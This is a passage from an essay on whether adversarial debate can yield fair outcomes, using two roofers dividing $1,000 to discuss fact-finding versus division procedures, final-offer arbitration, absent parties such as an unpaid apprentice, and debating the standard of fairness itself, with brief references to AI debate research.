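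This is a more realistic aim for a debate than proving that the outcome is fair. It could justify telling the faster roofer to pay without showing that $750 is the fair share. It would still require evidence that the debate finds the fairer side more often than a coin toss, which the experiments with human and AI judges did not test. Such evidence may also be impossible to get. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund notes that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers, and the same doubt could apply to the roofers' shares.

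Some theorists respond to deep disagreement by relying on fair procedure alone. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that people can reasonably disagree about any view of fairness, justice or legitimacy, and that a fair majority decision has authority anyway. Estlund argues that these two claims conflict if authority must rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, because people could also reasonably disagree with the view that fair majority decisions have authority. The rule "whatever wins the debate is fair" has the same weakness, because it is also a fairness standard that the losing roofer could reasonably reject.

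### Finding the facts and dividing the money

Perhaps the roofers need two procedures, one to establish the facts and another to divide the money. Thibaut and Walker, who compared adversarial and inquisitorial trials in experiments, argued in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) that disputes over what is true and disputes over how to divide something need different procedures. Sevier recounts their argument in detail.

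In a dispute over truth, everyone gains from the right answer. Two engineers may disagree about why a bridge cracked, but neither wants the next one to crack too. Thibaut and Walker thought that an investigator who controls both the evidence and the decision should settle such disputes, because one person with a single search strategy is more likely to collect the relevant information. In a dispute over division, one person's gain is the other's loss, so no answer will seem correct to both. For these disputes, they wanted the parties to control the evidence, because the parties know their own circumstances best and are more likely to feel that the process was fair when they have that control.

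They put all ordinary lawsuits and criminal trials in the second group, including disputes over who committed a crime. On their view, even an argument about how many hours the slower roofer worked is a dispute over division, because money depends on the answer. They proposed two stages for a few disputes that involve both truth and division and affect people beyond the parties.

The roofers could borrow this idea by having an investigator establish the hours and the output before they argue about how to divide the money. The investigator would have to record the facts relevant to every standard either roofer might propose. If the investigator recorded only the hours, the faster roofer would have no evidence to support paying by output.

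An investigator may not always be the best choice for the first stage, since two opposed advocates can be more accurate in Shin's model. Sevier's experiments suggest that the public doesn't share Thibaut and Walker's view of lawsuits. People thought that a murder case about who did it, and the part of a trial that decides liability, were mainly about truth, while the part that decides punishment was mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a court and its decision when the procedure suited the purpose of the dispute.

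Facts and values can also be hard to separate. Thibaut and Walker were responding to proposals for a "science court" that would settle factual questions in public policy. President Ford's administration supported the idea, but critics at a public hearing in 1976 doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from moral questions. Sevier describes a similar difficulty in *Churukian v. LaGest* (1959), where a Michigan court had to decide whether a driver had crossed an intersection carelessly. An investigator could measure the visibility, the speed of the other car and the width of the road. But one judge wrote that whether the other car was an immediate hazard was "a matter of human judgment".

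### The fairer of two offers

Even if all six assumptions hold, the judge may have found only the fairer of two unfair positions. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses to settle some salary disputes, has the same limit because the arbitrator must choose one side's proposed figure and can't choose one in between.

The hope is that both sides will make reasonable offers, and to some extent they should. Suppose the roofers don't know what the judge considers a fair share for the slower roofer, but think that any figure from $500 to $750 is equally likely. She will choose whichever offer is closer to her own figure. If the faster roofer proposes $500, the slower roofer's options include these:

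| Slower roofer's demand | Chance of winning | Slower roofer's average share |
|---|---|---|
| $650 | 70% | $605 |
| $750 | 50% | $625 |
| $850 | 30% | $605 |
| $1,000 | 0% | $500 |

The best demand is $750. By the same reasoning, the faster roofer's best response is to propose $500. The rule therefore discourages demands outside the range the judge might consider fair, but the two offers are still at opposite ends of that range. If the judge thinks $625 is fair, she has to choose an outcome $125 too high or too low.

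Letting her choose any figure would solve this problem but create others. If the roofers expect her to split the difference, each has a reason to exaggerate. She might also choose a figure that neither of them has argued against. She could announce it provisionally and give each roofer one more turn to point out anything she has missed.

### People who are not in the room

Suppose an apprentice spent five hours carrying shingles for the two roofers and has not been paid. If all three split the $1,000 by hours worked, the slower roofer would get $667, the faster one $222 and the apprentice $111. Each roofer would get more if only the two of them split it this way, so neither has any reason to mention the apprentice.

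Debate relies on the parties' opposed interests to bring out what either one leaves unsaid, but here both roofers can gain at the apprentice's expense. The judge could see only true facts, apply the hours standard perfectly and still award the roofers money that is owed to the apprentice under that standard.

A verdict can also affect people with no claim to the money. If other roofing crews copy it, slow workers may earn more and fast workers may look for other jobs. *Civil Procedure as the Regulation of Externalities* (2022) treats such side effects as central to the design of civil procedure. It argues that the varied goals of procedure all address externalities, the costs or benefits that litigation creates for others.

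A modest requirement for fairness is that nobody should lose a claim without a chance to defend it. If fairness required the judge to hear everyone a verdict might affect, no verdict would ever be fair, because she can't hear them all. She could ask both roofers who else worked on the job and penalise a false answer. She could also limit her ruling to the dispute between them and leave the apprentice free to claim a share from both. If the absent people are numerous or hard to reach, she could appoint someone to argue for them. But deciding who has a claim again requires a fairness standard, since someone who would pay only for shingles laid may think the apprentice is owed nothing.

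### Debating the standard itself

The roofers could instead debate whether to divide the money by hours or by output. They would need a different admission rule, because no checker can verify "people ought to be paid for their effort". The judge could admit such principles as arguments and still require proof of any facts the roofers use to support them. For example, the faster roofer might say that paying by hours encourages slow work, and records from other jobs could show whether it does.

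A debate of this kind can reveal that a party is inconsistent. Suppose the slower roofer was the faster worker on an earlier job and insisted on payment by output. That roofer now has to explain what is different this time or give up one position. The roofers can also test a standard on cases they agree about. If both think that someone who spent 100 hours laying one shingle should not get most of the money, they can't accept hours as the only standard.

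Agreement on such cases may narrow the dispute without ending it. If the judge has to choose between hours and output, she needs a further principle, such as choosing the standard that both roofers would have accepted before they knew who would be slower. One of them can then ask why that principle is right, and debating that would require yet another principle. At some point the judge has to rely on something the parties already accept or on a rule that someone with authority has chosen. Hampshire similarly expects that people will have to keep arguing about procedures, with both sides heard, because the rules for settling conflicts become part of the conflict.

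The rules that AI researchers Barnes and Christiano developed for debates between people might seem to avoid the problem, because the judge decides which answer is better instead of which is true. They made this change because truth can depend on how we interpret a statement. "The King of France is bald" could count as false, or as neither true nor false, since France has no king. Judging which answer is better also lets a judge prefer $750 to $500 without believing that $750 is exactly right.

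A judge asked to pick the better answer still has to know what makes an answer better. If the instructions don't include a standard, she will use her own, perhaps without noticing, and the debaters will try to guess it. The better of the two answers may also still be a bad one, as in final-offer arbitration.

If the roofers can't agree on a standard and no law or contract supplies one, the judge can report that the slower roofer would get $750 if pay is based on hours and $500 if it is based on output. Someone still has to choose a standard before anyone gets paid, but the roofers can see that they disagree about the standard and that recounting the shingles won't resolve it.
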